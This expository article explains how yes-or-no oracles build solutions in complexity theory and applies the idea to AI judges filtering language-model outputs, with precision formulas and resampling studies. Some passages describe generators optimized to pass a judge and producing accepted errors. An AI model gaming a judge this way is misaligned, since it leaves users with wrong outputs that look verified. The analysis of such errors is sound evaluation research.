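# When a reliable yes-or-no judge can safely drive a generator

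## How a yes-or-no oracle can build a solution

In computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve, a search-to-decision reduction is a method for constructing a solution by asking yes-or-no questions about whether solutions exist. For many problems, finding a solution this way takes only a modest number of extra questions beyond asking whether one exists.

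People who build artificial intelligence systems use a similar arrangement. A language model writes candidate answers, and a second program accepts, rejects or scores them to determine which are kept. The second program is often easier to build than a model that writes good answers unaided, so it would be useful if its reliability carried over to the answers it selects. In complexity theory, it provably does under certain conditions. In AI those conditions often fail, and a judge with an excellent record can then steer a generator towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. A judge drives a generator safely only if the selected answers meet the standard that people care about.

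### Deciding and finding

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full grid takes seconds. Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives a larger example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the friendship data can check a proposed group pair by pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group of 300.

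Problems of this kind make up the class NP. Under the usual definition (Hadzilacos, 2025, *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*), each problem in NP asks, for an input $x$, whether there is some $y$ for which a condition $P(x, y)$ holds, where $y$ is not much longer than $x$ and a computer can test the condition in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The string $y$ is called a certificate, like the completed Sudoku or the list of 300 friends.

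This definition gives two problems. The decision problem is to say whether a certificate exists. The search problem is to produce a certificate, or to report "none" if there isn't one. Any method that solves the search problem also solves the decision problem, since we can run it and check whether it returns a certificate. The converse is far from obvious, because a yes-or-no answer gives only one bit of information.

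To study the converse, complexity theorists use a hypothetical device called an oracle, which correctly answers any instance of one decision problem in a single step. They can then ask how much work it would still take to find a solution if each decision took only one step.

### Building a solution one variable at a time

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula built from variables that can be true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the decision problem asks whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ such choices, called assignments. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all of them.

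With an oracle for SAT, we can find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. We first ask whether the formula is satisfiable, and stop if it isn't. Otherwise we set the first variable to true, simplify the formula, and ask whether the result is still satisfiable. If it is, we keep the value, and if not, we change it to false. We then do the same for each remaining variable.

Take this formula with three variables:

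(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment has to make every clause true. The full run takes four questions.

| Question to the oracle | What is left to satisfy | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any assignment work? | all three clauses | yes | go on |
| Does any work with x1 = true? | x3 and (not x2 or not x3) | yes | keep x1 = true |
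| Does any work with x1 = true and x2 = true? | x3 and not x3 | no | set x2 = false |
| Does it work with x1 = true, x2 = false and x3 = true? | nothing | yes | keep x3 = true |

The answer in the third row is "no" because no value of x3 works when x1 and x2 are both true. With x1 true, the second clause forces x3 to be true, but adding x2 makes the third clause force x3 to be false. The procedure then sets x2 to false without asking the oracle about it. This is safe because, according to lecture notes from Boston University, a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two formulas obtained by setting one variable to true or false is satisfiable. The oracle had already confirmed that some solution has x1 true, and since none of those solutions has x2 true, at least one must have x2 false.

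The oracle answered "no" to x2 = true only because of the choice already made. The assignment x1 = false, x2 = true, x3 = false satisfies all three clauses, and Hadzilacos's version of the procedure, which tries false before true, finds this solution. So the oracle guarantees that the procedure finds a solution, but the order of the attempts determines which one.

The procedure asks one opening question plus one per variable. For three variables that makes four questions, which is hardly better than checking all eight assignments by hand. For 100 variables, though, it needs only 101, while there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments. The remaining work is substituting values into the formula, and each substitution takes time proportional to the formula's length. Counting each call to the oracle as one step, Hadzilacos puts the total at no more than the order of the length squared. *Efficiently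 Listing Projected Trees* gives the general form of the bound.

*Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) considers any problem in which fixing one bit of the solution splits an instance in two. If deciding takes time $f$, splitting takes time $s$ and the solution has $d$ bits, then finding a solution takes time on the order of $(f + s) \cdot d$, provided that neither $f$ nor $s$ grows sharply as the splitting continues.

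Complexity theorists call a problem self-reducible when an oracle for its decision version is enough to solve its search version in polynomial time. For SAT, every question to the oracle can be about a strictly smaller instance of the same problem, a property that *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022) calls downward self-reducibility. All NP-complete problems are self-reducible, though the construction is not always as direct as for SAT.

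The same approach can find a best solution as well as an acceptable one. An independent set in a network is a group of nodes with no links between them. To find the largest, Hadzilacos first asks the oracle whether there is an independent set of size 1, then size 2, and so on until the answer is no. The last size to get a yes is the maximum, $k$. The second stage deletes each node in turn, asks whether the remaining network still has an independent set of size $k$, and puts the node back only if the answer is no. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest tour of a list of cities, counting upwards would take too long, because the cost can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it down. Halving the range of possible costs with each question is fast enough. If the cheapest tour costs at most a million, about 20 questions find its exact cost.

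A fast oracle for SAT remains hypothetical. Computational Complexity still listed P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method, as open on 3 December 2026, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that any method for 3-SAT (the version with three variables per clause) needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. The algorithm does not supply a usable oracle. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from its parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could ever store.

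### What the procedure depends on

The construction works because the oracle answers questions about unfinished solutions, all its answers to the procedure's questions are correct, and anyone can check the finished solution without the oracle.

Building a solution this way depends on being able to ask the oracle about unfinished solutions. A SAT oracle can answer such questions because fixing x1 leaves another formula. Factoring shows what happens without them. The Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena primality test decides in polynomial time, without error, whether a whole number is a product of two smaller ones. Yet Hadzilacos notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find the factors, and much of cryptography relies on there being none. Knowing for certain that a 600-digit number is composite therefore brings us no closer to its factors. An oracle for "does this number have a factor between 2 and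 $k$?" would help, because each answer would show which part of the range to search next. Halving the range repeatedly would find the smallest factor in at most about as many questions as the number has binary digits.

Some problems in NP probably have no such reduction. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) constructed a candidate in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*. Assuming that deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time differ, no polynomial-time procedure can use an oracle for the decision version of their problem to solve the search version. Roughly, this assumption means that finding a solution remains harder than checking one even for computations allowed $2^{c \cdot 2^n}$ steps. Whether the weaker assumption P ≠ NP would suffice was open when they wrote. Their problem is artificial and cannot be NP-complete, so the result does not affect the reduction for SAT.

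The oracle needs to be right on every question because the procedure never goes back. Each answer fixes a value that all later questions depend on, so a single false "yes" at x2 = true would have left the procedure trying to satisfy "x3 and not x3". An oracle that is right on most inputs calls for a different kind of construction. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys such constructions.

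The finished solution can be checked without trusting whatever produced it. Substituting x1 = true, x2 = false and x3 = true into the formula makes every clause true, however those values were found. *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems* (Ben-David and Ebtehaj, 2026) defines a search problem as a set of valid input–output pairs, and calls it verifiable if a polynomial-time program can tell whether a given pair belongs to the set. The check is redundant if the oracle is perfect, but if the oracle is doubtful, it stops a bad assignment from passing as a good one. It cannot catch a false "no" to the very first question, because then there is no assignment to check.

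### Generators and judges in AI

In AI, the builder is a generator, meaning whatever proposes outputs. This is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore produce many different answers, some better than others.

The oracle's counterpart is a judge, which accepts, rejects or scores a generator's outputs. A reward model is a judge that gives each output a numerical score, and developers commonly train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. A critic, often itself a language model, grades an output or points out its faults. A classifier sorts outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Software test suites and programs that check mathematical proofs are also judges. A judge that gives scores can be turned into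 a yes-or-no judge by setting a threshold.

The true standard is the requirement that the outputs are meant to satisfy. For a sorting program, the standard might be that it sorts every possible list correctly, while the judge is a suite of fifty tests. The judge only approximates the standard, so it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts, such as a program that passes all fifty tests but fails on an empty list. A false negative is a good output that the judge rejects, perhaps because one of the tests contains a mistake. A false positive is also called an accepted error, which is the more useful name once somebody is relying on the output.

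A judge's true positive rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. A judge that passes 90 of 100 correct programs and 5 of 100 faulty ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Both rates depend on the programs used to measure them. A different generator, or the same generator optimized to pass the judge, may produce kinds of faulty programs that the judge catches less often.

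A judge can steer a generator in five main ways. The simplest is to discard each finished output that the judge rejects. Another is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. A judge that can assess unfinished work can guide the generator at each step, which is the method most similar to the SAT procedure. Developers can also train the generator on the judge's verdicts so that it produces acceptable outputs more often. Finally, a search program can look directly for outputs that the judge accepts, with little or no regard for what the generator would normally write.

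Most AI judges are a poor match for the oracle. They typically score finished outputs, and a reward model trained on complete answers may be of little use for judging half an answer, let alone for telling whether a good ending is still possible. They also make mistakes, and there is usually no independent check on their verdicts. Mathematics is the main exception. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points to a computer-generated formal proof of the Navier–Stokes result, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and software can check such a proof line by line, whatever produced it. Nobody has a comparable program for legal advice, a research summary or a business plan. Developers use a judge for those outputs because they lack a practical way to apply the true standard, so they cannot tell an accepted error from a success.

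## Search with an oracle that sometimes errs

Suppose we replace the perfect SAT oracle with a program that is usually right. The construction for the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3) took four questions. The table shows what happens if the program gets one of them wrong and answers every other question correctly.

| Question | Wrong answer | Resulting assignment | Final check |
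|---|---|---|---|
| Does any assignment work? | no | none | nothing to check |
| Does any work with x1 = true? | no | x1 = false, x2 = true, x3 = false | passes |
| Does any work with x1 = true and x2 = true? | yes | x1 = true, x2 = true, x3 = false | fails |
| Does it work with x1 = true, x2 = false and x3 = true? | no | x1 = true, x2 = false, x3 = false | fails |

After the false "yes", the remaining formula is "x3 and not x3", which no value of x3 satisfies. The program correctly answers that x3 = true does not work, so the procedure sets x3 to false, which breaks the clause (not x1 or x3). The false "no" in the last row rules out the only value that completes the solution, so the procedure breaks the same clause. The false "no" to x1 = true does no harm, because the formula has another solution in which x1 is false.

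Substituting the finished assignment into the formula exposes both failures, so the search ends without a solution instead of returning a wrong one. Without this check, the procedure would return "true, true, false" with no sign that one of the oracle's four answers was wrong. If the oracle wrongly answers "no" to the opening question, there is no assignment to check, so with a fallible oracle "none" only means that the search did not find a solution.

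Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, use a version of the search that answers "yes" only when it has a satisfying assignment. Their version also narrows down where the program went wrong. At each step, it takes a formula that the program called satisfiable and asks the program about the two formulas made by setting the next variable to true and to false. If the program answers "no" to both, its three answers contradict one another, so it has misjudged at least one of the three formulas. After the false "yes" above, the three formulas would be "x3 and not x3" and the two made by setting x3 to true and to false.

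How much a failed search matters depends on how the mistakes arise. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, the search asks 101 questions. If the program has an independent 1% chance of error on each question, it gets them all right in about 36% of searches. The check shows which searches succeeded, so a few repetitions would usually be enough. But most programs give the same answer whenever they get the same question, so running the search again repeats the same mistake unless the search can vary its questions.

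### An oracle that is right on most inputs

Average-case complexity measures a program by the share of inputs it gets right when the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A program can score very well on this measure and still be useless for search. Bogdanov and Trevisan show this with a binary search that treats solutions as numbers and looks for the smallest. At each step, the search asks an oracle whether there is a solution no larger than $w$, and the answer halves the remaining range. Suppose solutions have 100 bits and the oracle is wrong only when $w$ is within $2^{80}$ of the smallest solution. The oracle is then wrong for about two in a million random values of $w$. But after about 20 questions, every later $w$ falls within that distance, so the search never finds the other 80 bits.

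Bogdanov and Trevisan then describe a method that avoids this problem, published by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 1992. Assume for now that each input $x$ has at most one solution, with $m$ bits. For each position $i$, the search queries the oracle on whether $x$ has a solution whose $i$th bit is 1. Together, the answers give the solution. No query depends on an earlier answer, so a wrong answer cannot lead the search to queries on which the oracle errs more often. If the oracle is right on a $1 - \delta/m$ fraction of all these queries, the search works on at least a $1 - \delta$ fraction of inputs.

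The proof uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here the search asks $m$ questions with an average error of $\delta/m$, so the sum is $\delta$. For example, a million inputs with 100-bit solutions require 100 million questions. An oracle that is wrong on one question in 10,000 makes 10,000 mistakes. At worst each mistake spoils a different input, so the search still works on at least 99% of the inputs. An oracle that is wrong on 1% of questions makes a million mistakes, enough to spoil every input. The bound holds even when the mistakes are not independent, as is usually the case for a program.

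The assumption of a single solution matters even when the oracle is perfect. The three-clause formula has two solutions, one with x1 and x3 true and the other with only x2 true. The oracle correctly answers yes when asked whether a solution exists with x1 true, and does the same for x2 and x3. But setting all three to true breaks the last clause, because the answer for x2 refers to a different solution from the other two.

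To isolate one solution, the search adds random conditions, a technique from Valiant and Vazirani. If we require an even number of the three variables to be true, only the solution with x1 and x3 true remains, and the questions now identify it correctly. In general, the search picks a random hash function, which maps each possible solution to a new string of bits, and keeps only the solutions whose new strings start with $j$ zeros. Each additional required zero removes about half of the remaining solutions. If there were about $2^j$ solutions to begin with, the probability that exactly one survives does not shrink as the problem grows. Because the number of solutions is unknown, the search tries every $j$ from 1 to $m$ and tests each resulting string against the original problem.

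This raises the number of questions to $m^2$, so according to Bogdanov and Trevisan, the oracle must fail on less than a $1/m^2$ fraction of instances for the argument to be useful. For 100-bit solutions, that is fewer than one in 10,000. With this construction, if every NP problem has a decision method that is good on average for uniformly random inputs, every NP problem also has a search method that is good on average for those inputs.

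### Recovering a secret from a poor predictor

For some problems, an oracle only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The best-known case concerns a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Somebody picks a secret string $x$ of $n$ bits and publishes $f(x)$. Each question to the oracle is another $n$-bit string $r$, which marks some of the positions in $x$. The correct answer is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of ones in the marked positions, and 0 otherwise. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, proved that an oracle that answers a $1/2 + \varepsilon$ fraction of questions correctly is enough to find $x$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

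If the predictor were perfect, we could read off the bits by asking questions that each mark a single position. The lecture notes *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem* point out that this may fail completely when the predictor is imperfect. Only $n$ of the $2^n$ possible questions mark a single position, and the predictor could be wrong on all of them while being right on almost all the others.

To solve this, we replace each fixed question with a pair of random ones. To find bit $i$ of $x$, we choose $r$ at random, ask about $r$, and then ask about $r$ with the mark at position $i$ flipped. The correct answers differ exactly when bit $i$ is 1. For example, if $x$ is 101 and $r$ is 011, the marked positions of $x$ contain one 1, so the answer is 1. Flipping the first mark gives 111, and the marked positions now contain two 1s, so the answer is 0. The answers differ, so the first bit of $x$ is 1.

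The two questions are closely related, but each on its own is a uniformly random string, so the predictor's overall accuracy applies to each one for every $i$. In *Notes for Lecture 8* (Trevisan and Tulsiani, 2005), a predictor that is right on 7/8 of questions answers both correctly at least 3/4 of the time. A majority vote over repeated trials then determines each bit, and the number of trials only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

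This stops working once accuracy falls to 3/4, because the two error rates can then add up to a half. A predictor that is right 60% of the time could give a misleading pair in 80% of trials. We therefore need to know one answer in each pair without asking for it, which we can do by guessing. Suppose we pick ten random strings and guess the correct answers for them. Adding the strings bit by bit, modulo 2, gives 1,024 combinations. The correct answer for each combination is the sum of the answers for its parts, so ten correct guesses give us all 1,024 answers. We only have to ask the predictor for the other answer in each pair, and it is right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Any two combinations are independent, which is enough to show that a majority vote over $M$ of them is wrong with probability at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2 M)$.

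We don't know which guesses are correct, but there are only 1,024 ways to guess ten bits, so we can try them all. Each produces a candidate for $x$, and we compute $f$ on the candidate to check whether the result matches the published value. Without this test, we couldn't tell which candidate was right. For a 100-bit secret and a predictor that is right 60% of the time, the bounds in the lecture notes imply that 13 random strings give at least a 69% chance of success. That takes 819,200 questions and at most 8,192 tests, compared with about $10^{30}$ possible secrets.

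### Learning with errors

The same kind of randomisation works for learning with errors, a problem that many cryptographic systems rely on. The secret $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers from 0 to $p - 1$, where $p$ is prime and all arithmetic is modulo $p$. Each sample consists of a random list $a$ and a number $b = \langle s, a \rangle + e$. The term $\langle s, a \rangle$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $e$ is a random error, usually small. The search problem is to find $s$. The decision problem is only to tell such samples from pairs in which $b$ is completely random.

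Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, an updated version of a 2005 paper, shows how to find the secret one entry at a time. To test the guess that the first entry $s_1$ equals $k$, we pick a random number $l$ for each sample, add $l$ to the first entry of $a$, and add $l \cdot k$ to $b$. Writing $a'$ and $b'$ for the new values, we get

$$b' = \langle s, a' \rangle + e + l\,(k - s_1).$$

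If the guess is right, the last term is zero and the new pair is a valid sample with the same error. If it is wrong, the last term is uniformly random because $p$ is prime, so $b'$ is too. The decision program can tell these cases apart. Each entry takes at most $p$ guesses, so at most $np$ tests recover the whole secret, and the method is efficient as long as $p$ is at most polynomial in $n$.

This requires a decision program that is almost always right, whatever the secret. Regev shows how to build one from a program that does only slightly better than chance, and only for a small share of secrets. We choose a random list $t$ and add $\langle a, t \rangle$ to each $b$. This changes the secret from $s$ to $s + t$, which is uniformly random whatever $s$ was, while completely random pairs stay that way. If the program works for one secret in 100, 1,000 random shifts will almost certainly include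 one for which it works. For each shift, we compare how often the program accepts the shifted samples with how often it accepts pure noise. If the rates clearly differ for any shift, the samples contain a secret.

*Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) calls this change of secret a standard random self-reduction. A problem is random self-reducible if we can turn any instance into random instances whose answers reveal the answer to the original. Good average performance over all instances then guarantees good performance on each one, since no instance is harder than a typical one.

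Regev's reduction assumes plenty of independent samples. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) adapts it to a fixed set of samples that every test shares. This makes the tests dependent, but the union bound still applies. The decision program errs with probability at most $3n^{-4}$ per test, and there are $gn$ tests, one for each of the $g$ possible values of each of the $n$ entries, so the chance of any wrong answer is at most $3g/n^3$.

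### Checking a program with its own answers

Each of these searches ends with a solution we can test. A "no" answer comes without a solution, but for some problems we can check it by asking the same program more questions. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea as program checking. A checker takes a program and a single input. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the program's answer to this input is wrong.

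One example is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. If the program answers that they are the same, the checker uses further questions to work out which nodes correspond, then compares the links directly. If the program answers that they differ, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its node names, and asks which network the result matches. When the networks do differ, a correct program can always identify the match. When they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue to the checker's choice, so the program's answers agree with it at most half the time. The probability that a wrong answer of "different" passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

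A checker tests one answer at a time. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the definition allows either verdict.

### Accuracy on the questions the search asks

An oracle's accuracy is defined over a distribution of questions, and a search may draw its questions from a different one. Suppose the oracle errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on questions from a distribution $D$, and the search is never more than $C$ times as likely as $D$ to produce any given question. Then each answer in the search is wrong with probability at most $C\varepsilon$, and the chance of at least one mistake in $m$ questions is at most $mC\varepsilon$. Bogdanov and Trevisan include the same condition in their definition of a reduction between average-case problems, with $C$ at most polynomial in the input size.

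For Goldreich–Levin, $C$ is 1, because each question is uniformly random, as are the questions used to measure the predictor's accuracy. In the halving search, the late questions always fall in a zone that random questions hit about twice in a million, so $C$ is at least 500,000. The oracle's excellent average accuracy is then almost no evidence that the answers the search depends on are correct.

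Nobody knows how to randomise questions about SAT in the same way, and Bogdanov and Trevisan describe evidence that it may be impossible. Under standard assumptions, no reduction that fixes all its questions in advance can turn an arbitrary oracle that is good on average into a method that solves every SAT instance. Reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers might still work.

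Gutfreund and colleagues show that requiring an efficient SAT program to do well on every distribution does not avoid the problem. If P ≠ NP, then for any deterministic polynomial-time program that tries to decide SAT, some efficient sampler produces formulas on which it errs more than one time in six, for infinitely many input lengths. To find such formulas, they write a formula that encodes "there is a satisfiable formula of length $n$ on which the search using this program fails", choosing $n$ so that the statement is true, and run the search on it. If the program answers "no", it is wrong about this formula. If the search fails later, it leaves three formulas, and the program is wrong about at least one of them. If the search succeeds, its solution contains a satisfiable formula on which the search fails, and running the search on that formula reveals a mistake.

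Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* later raised the provable error rate for randomised programs from just under 1/6 to just under 1/3, assuming that such programs cannot solve every problem in NP efficiently. The hard distribution depends on the program, so correcting the program on formulas from that distribution produces a new program with its own hard distribution.

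## Filtering finished outputs by accept or reject

Many AI judges can only assess finished outputs, so they cannot guide a search one variable at a time as the SAT oracle does. They can still filter outputs through rejection sampling, in which the generator writes complete outputs until the judge accepts one, and the user receives that output.

How far the user can trust it depends on the generator's success rate $p$ (the share of its outputs that meet the true standard), the judge's true positive rate $\tau$ and its false positive rate $f$. Each draw produces a good output that the judge accepts with probability $\tau p$, and a bad output that it accepts with probability $f(1-p)$. The share of accepted outputs that are good, called the precision, is therefore

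$$\text{precision} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones. The table shows its verdicts on 100,000 outputs at three levels of difficulty.

| Success rate $p$ | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Precision | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 1,400 | 95% | 97.1% |
| 0.02 | 1,900 | 1,960 | 49% | 97.9% |
| 0.001 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 98.0% |

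The judge is most accurate in the last row, where about 21 of every 22 outputs it accepts are wrong. Its accuracy there is 98% because nearly all the outputs are wrong and it rejects most of them, but the user sees only the ones it accepts.

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted output is good are $\tau/f$ times the odds for a fresh draw, so this judge multiplies the odds by 47.5. At $p = 0.001$ the odds start at 1 to 999, and a precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Reaching that precision requires a ratio of about 19,000, so at the same true positive rate the judge could accept only one in 20,000 bad outputs. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would lift the precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

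False rejections mostly slow the generator down. If $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ is the chance that the judge accepts a draw, the generator needs $1/s$ draws on average, or about 48 in the last row. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the shortfall from perfect selection using Youden's index, $J = \tau - f$, along with $p$ and $s$. $J$ alone can mislead when good outputs are rare. Judges with $(\tau, f)$ of (93%, 0%), (95%, 2%) and (98%, 5%) all have $J = 0.93$, but at $p = 0.02$ their precisions are 100%, 49% and 29%.

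Real judges vary widely in the kind of error they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews measurements of both false positives and false negatives. One language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If we treat these figures as rates and put them into the formula with $p = 0.3$, the first judge has a precision of 52% and the second 93%. The second is a much better filter even though it rejects more than twice as many correct answers. The comparison is rough because the wrong answers in the second test were artificially corrupted, and these may be easier to catch than a generator's own mistakes.

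### What more draws can achieve

In practice developers limit the number of draws to some $N$. Write $a = \tau p$ for the chance that a draw is good and the judge accepts it. The $k$th draw supplies a good output if the judge rejects the first $k-1$ and then accepts a good one, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding these up for all $k$ from 1 to $N$ gives the chance of ending with a good output:

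$$S = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds if the system draws all $N$ outputs and picks at random among those the judge accepts. The bracketed term is the chance that the judge accepts at least one output, and $a/s$ is the precision. More draws push the bracketed term towards 1 but don't change the precision, so the formula's value cannot exceed $a/s$.

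For the judge above and $p = 0.02$, the formula gives these results:

| Draws | Some draw is good | User gets a good output | User gets a bad output | User gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 87% | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 49% | 51% | almost 0% |

In a batch of 1,000 draws, the judge accepts about 19 good outputs and about 20 bad ones. The batch almost certainly contains a good output, but the judge's verdicts do not distinguish it from the bad ones that were also accepted.

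The ceiling matters less with few draws. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most $Nf$ compared with a judge that has the same true positive rate and no false positives. For five draws and $f = 0.02$, that is at most 10 percentage points.

False rejections matter more when the generator has few attempts. Iyengar analysed an AI agent's attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring a language-model judge's approval lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the judge's threshold using a small labelled sample, selected no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A missing patch and a wrong patch both leave an issue unresolved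 in this measure, so someone who has to clean up after wrong patches might still prefer the filter.

Extra draws make up for false rejections only if the judge sometimes accepts a good output. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests judge programs that language models write for agents' tasks. In each condition of one experiment, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything submitted for their task, good or bad. These programs accounted for over 93% of all false rejections, and extra draws would not help on their tasks.

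### Resampling against unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer code. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the basic unit tests as the judge and much larger test suites as the true standard. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, then ran the programs that passed the basic tests against the larger suites. One program that passed the basic tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. The basic tests missed this error because their lists contained only integers.

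Models that were less likely to write a correct program in one attempt had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the larger test suite. For some weak models, even the programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. These models cannot match GPT-4o's accuracy by resampling, no matter how many samples they draw. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor basic tests.

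Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to returning a correct program, 0 to returning no program, and a penalty to accepting an incorrect one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the draws themselves carried no penalty.

A limit on the number of draws makes sense because tasks differ in difficulty, even though on any one task a later draw is as good as an earlier one. The judge accepts something for most easy tasks within a few draws, so later draws go mainly to hard tasks, where more of the accepted outputs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests catch 75% of wrong programs and reject no correct ones. A program accepted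 on the first draw is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second draw and 42% on the third.

If the penalty for an accepted error is four times the value of a correct program, a program is worth returning only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. In this model, only the first draw meets that threshold. At a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to 91%, and it is better not to use the generator at all. Accepted errors rose sharply with further draws for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

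### Why average success rates mislead

Variation between tasks also makes forecasts based on an average success rate too optimistic. An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows by how much. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. Hou selected one answer per question using an exact grader whose verdicts were flipped at random at a fixed rate. Because the grader could only accept or reject, choosing the best of 32 meant choosing an accepted answer. On average, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct, and the last column applies the precision formula to that average.

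| Verdicts flipped | Selected answers that were correct | Forecast from the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% |

When none of the judge's verdicts were flipped, selection got 77.2% of the questions right, which is every question with at least one correct answer among the 32. A 10% error rate removed 43% of the gain over picking at random. At a 30% error rate, selecting with the judge did worse than taking the model's most common answer, which needs no judge and was correct for 45.5% of questions. A judge that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as coin flips.

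The forecasts are too high because precision climbs steeply when $p$ is small and then levels off. Questions that the model almost never solves therefore lower the average more than easy questions raise it. If $\tau$ and $f$ are the same for every task and $\tau$ is larger than $f$, the average precision cannot exceed the precision at the average success rate.

Hou flipped the verdicts on randomly chosen answers, but a real judge tends to be fooled by particular kinds of mistake, so the percentages may not carry over to other judges. The percentages also apply only to selection, and training the model on the same noisy verdicts did far less damage.

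Iyengar reports an even wider gap between what a generator can produce and what a system selects. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Ten attempts include a correct one 61% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts per problem, the model answers 98% of the problems correctly at least once, but majority voting picks the right answer for only about 43%.

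### Choosing a threshold

A judge that gives scores has a different pair of error rates for each threshold. Plotting $\tau$ against $f$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The loosest threshold accepts everything, so its point is at the top right, where both rates are 1. Tightening the threshold moves the point towards the origin, where the judge accepts nothing.

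Precision depends on the ratio $\tau/f$, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. As the threshold tightens, this ratio approaches the slope $m$ of the curve itself at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of rejection sampling on a given question then approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}.$$

The same limit applies to keeping the highest-scoring of many outputs, unless the judge scores some good outputs higher than any bad one. In that case, a strict enough threshold accepts only good outputs, and the average number of draws needed to get one is finite.

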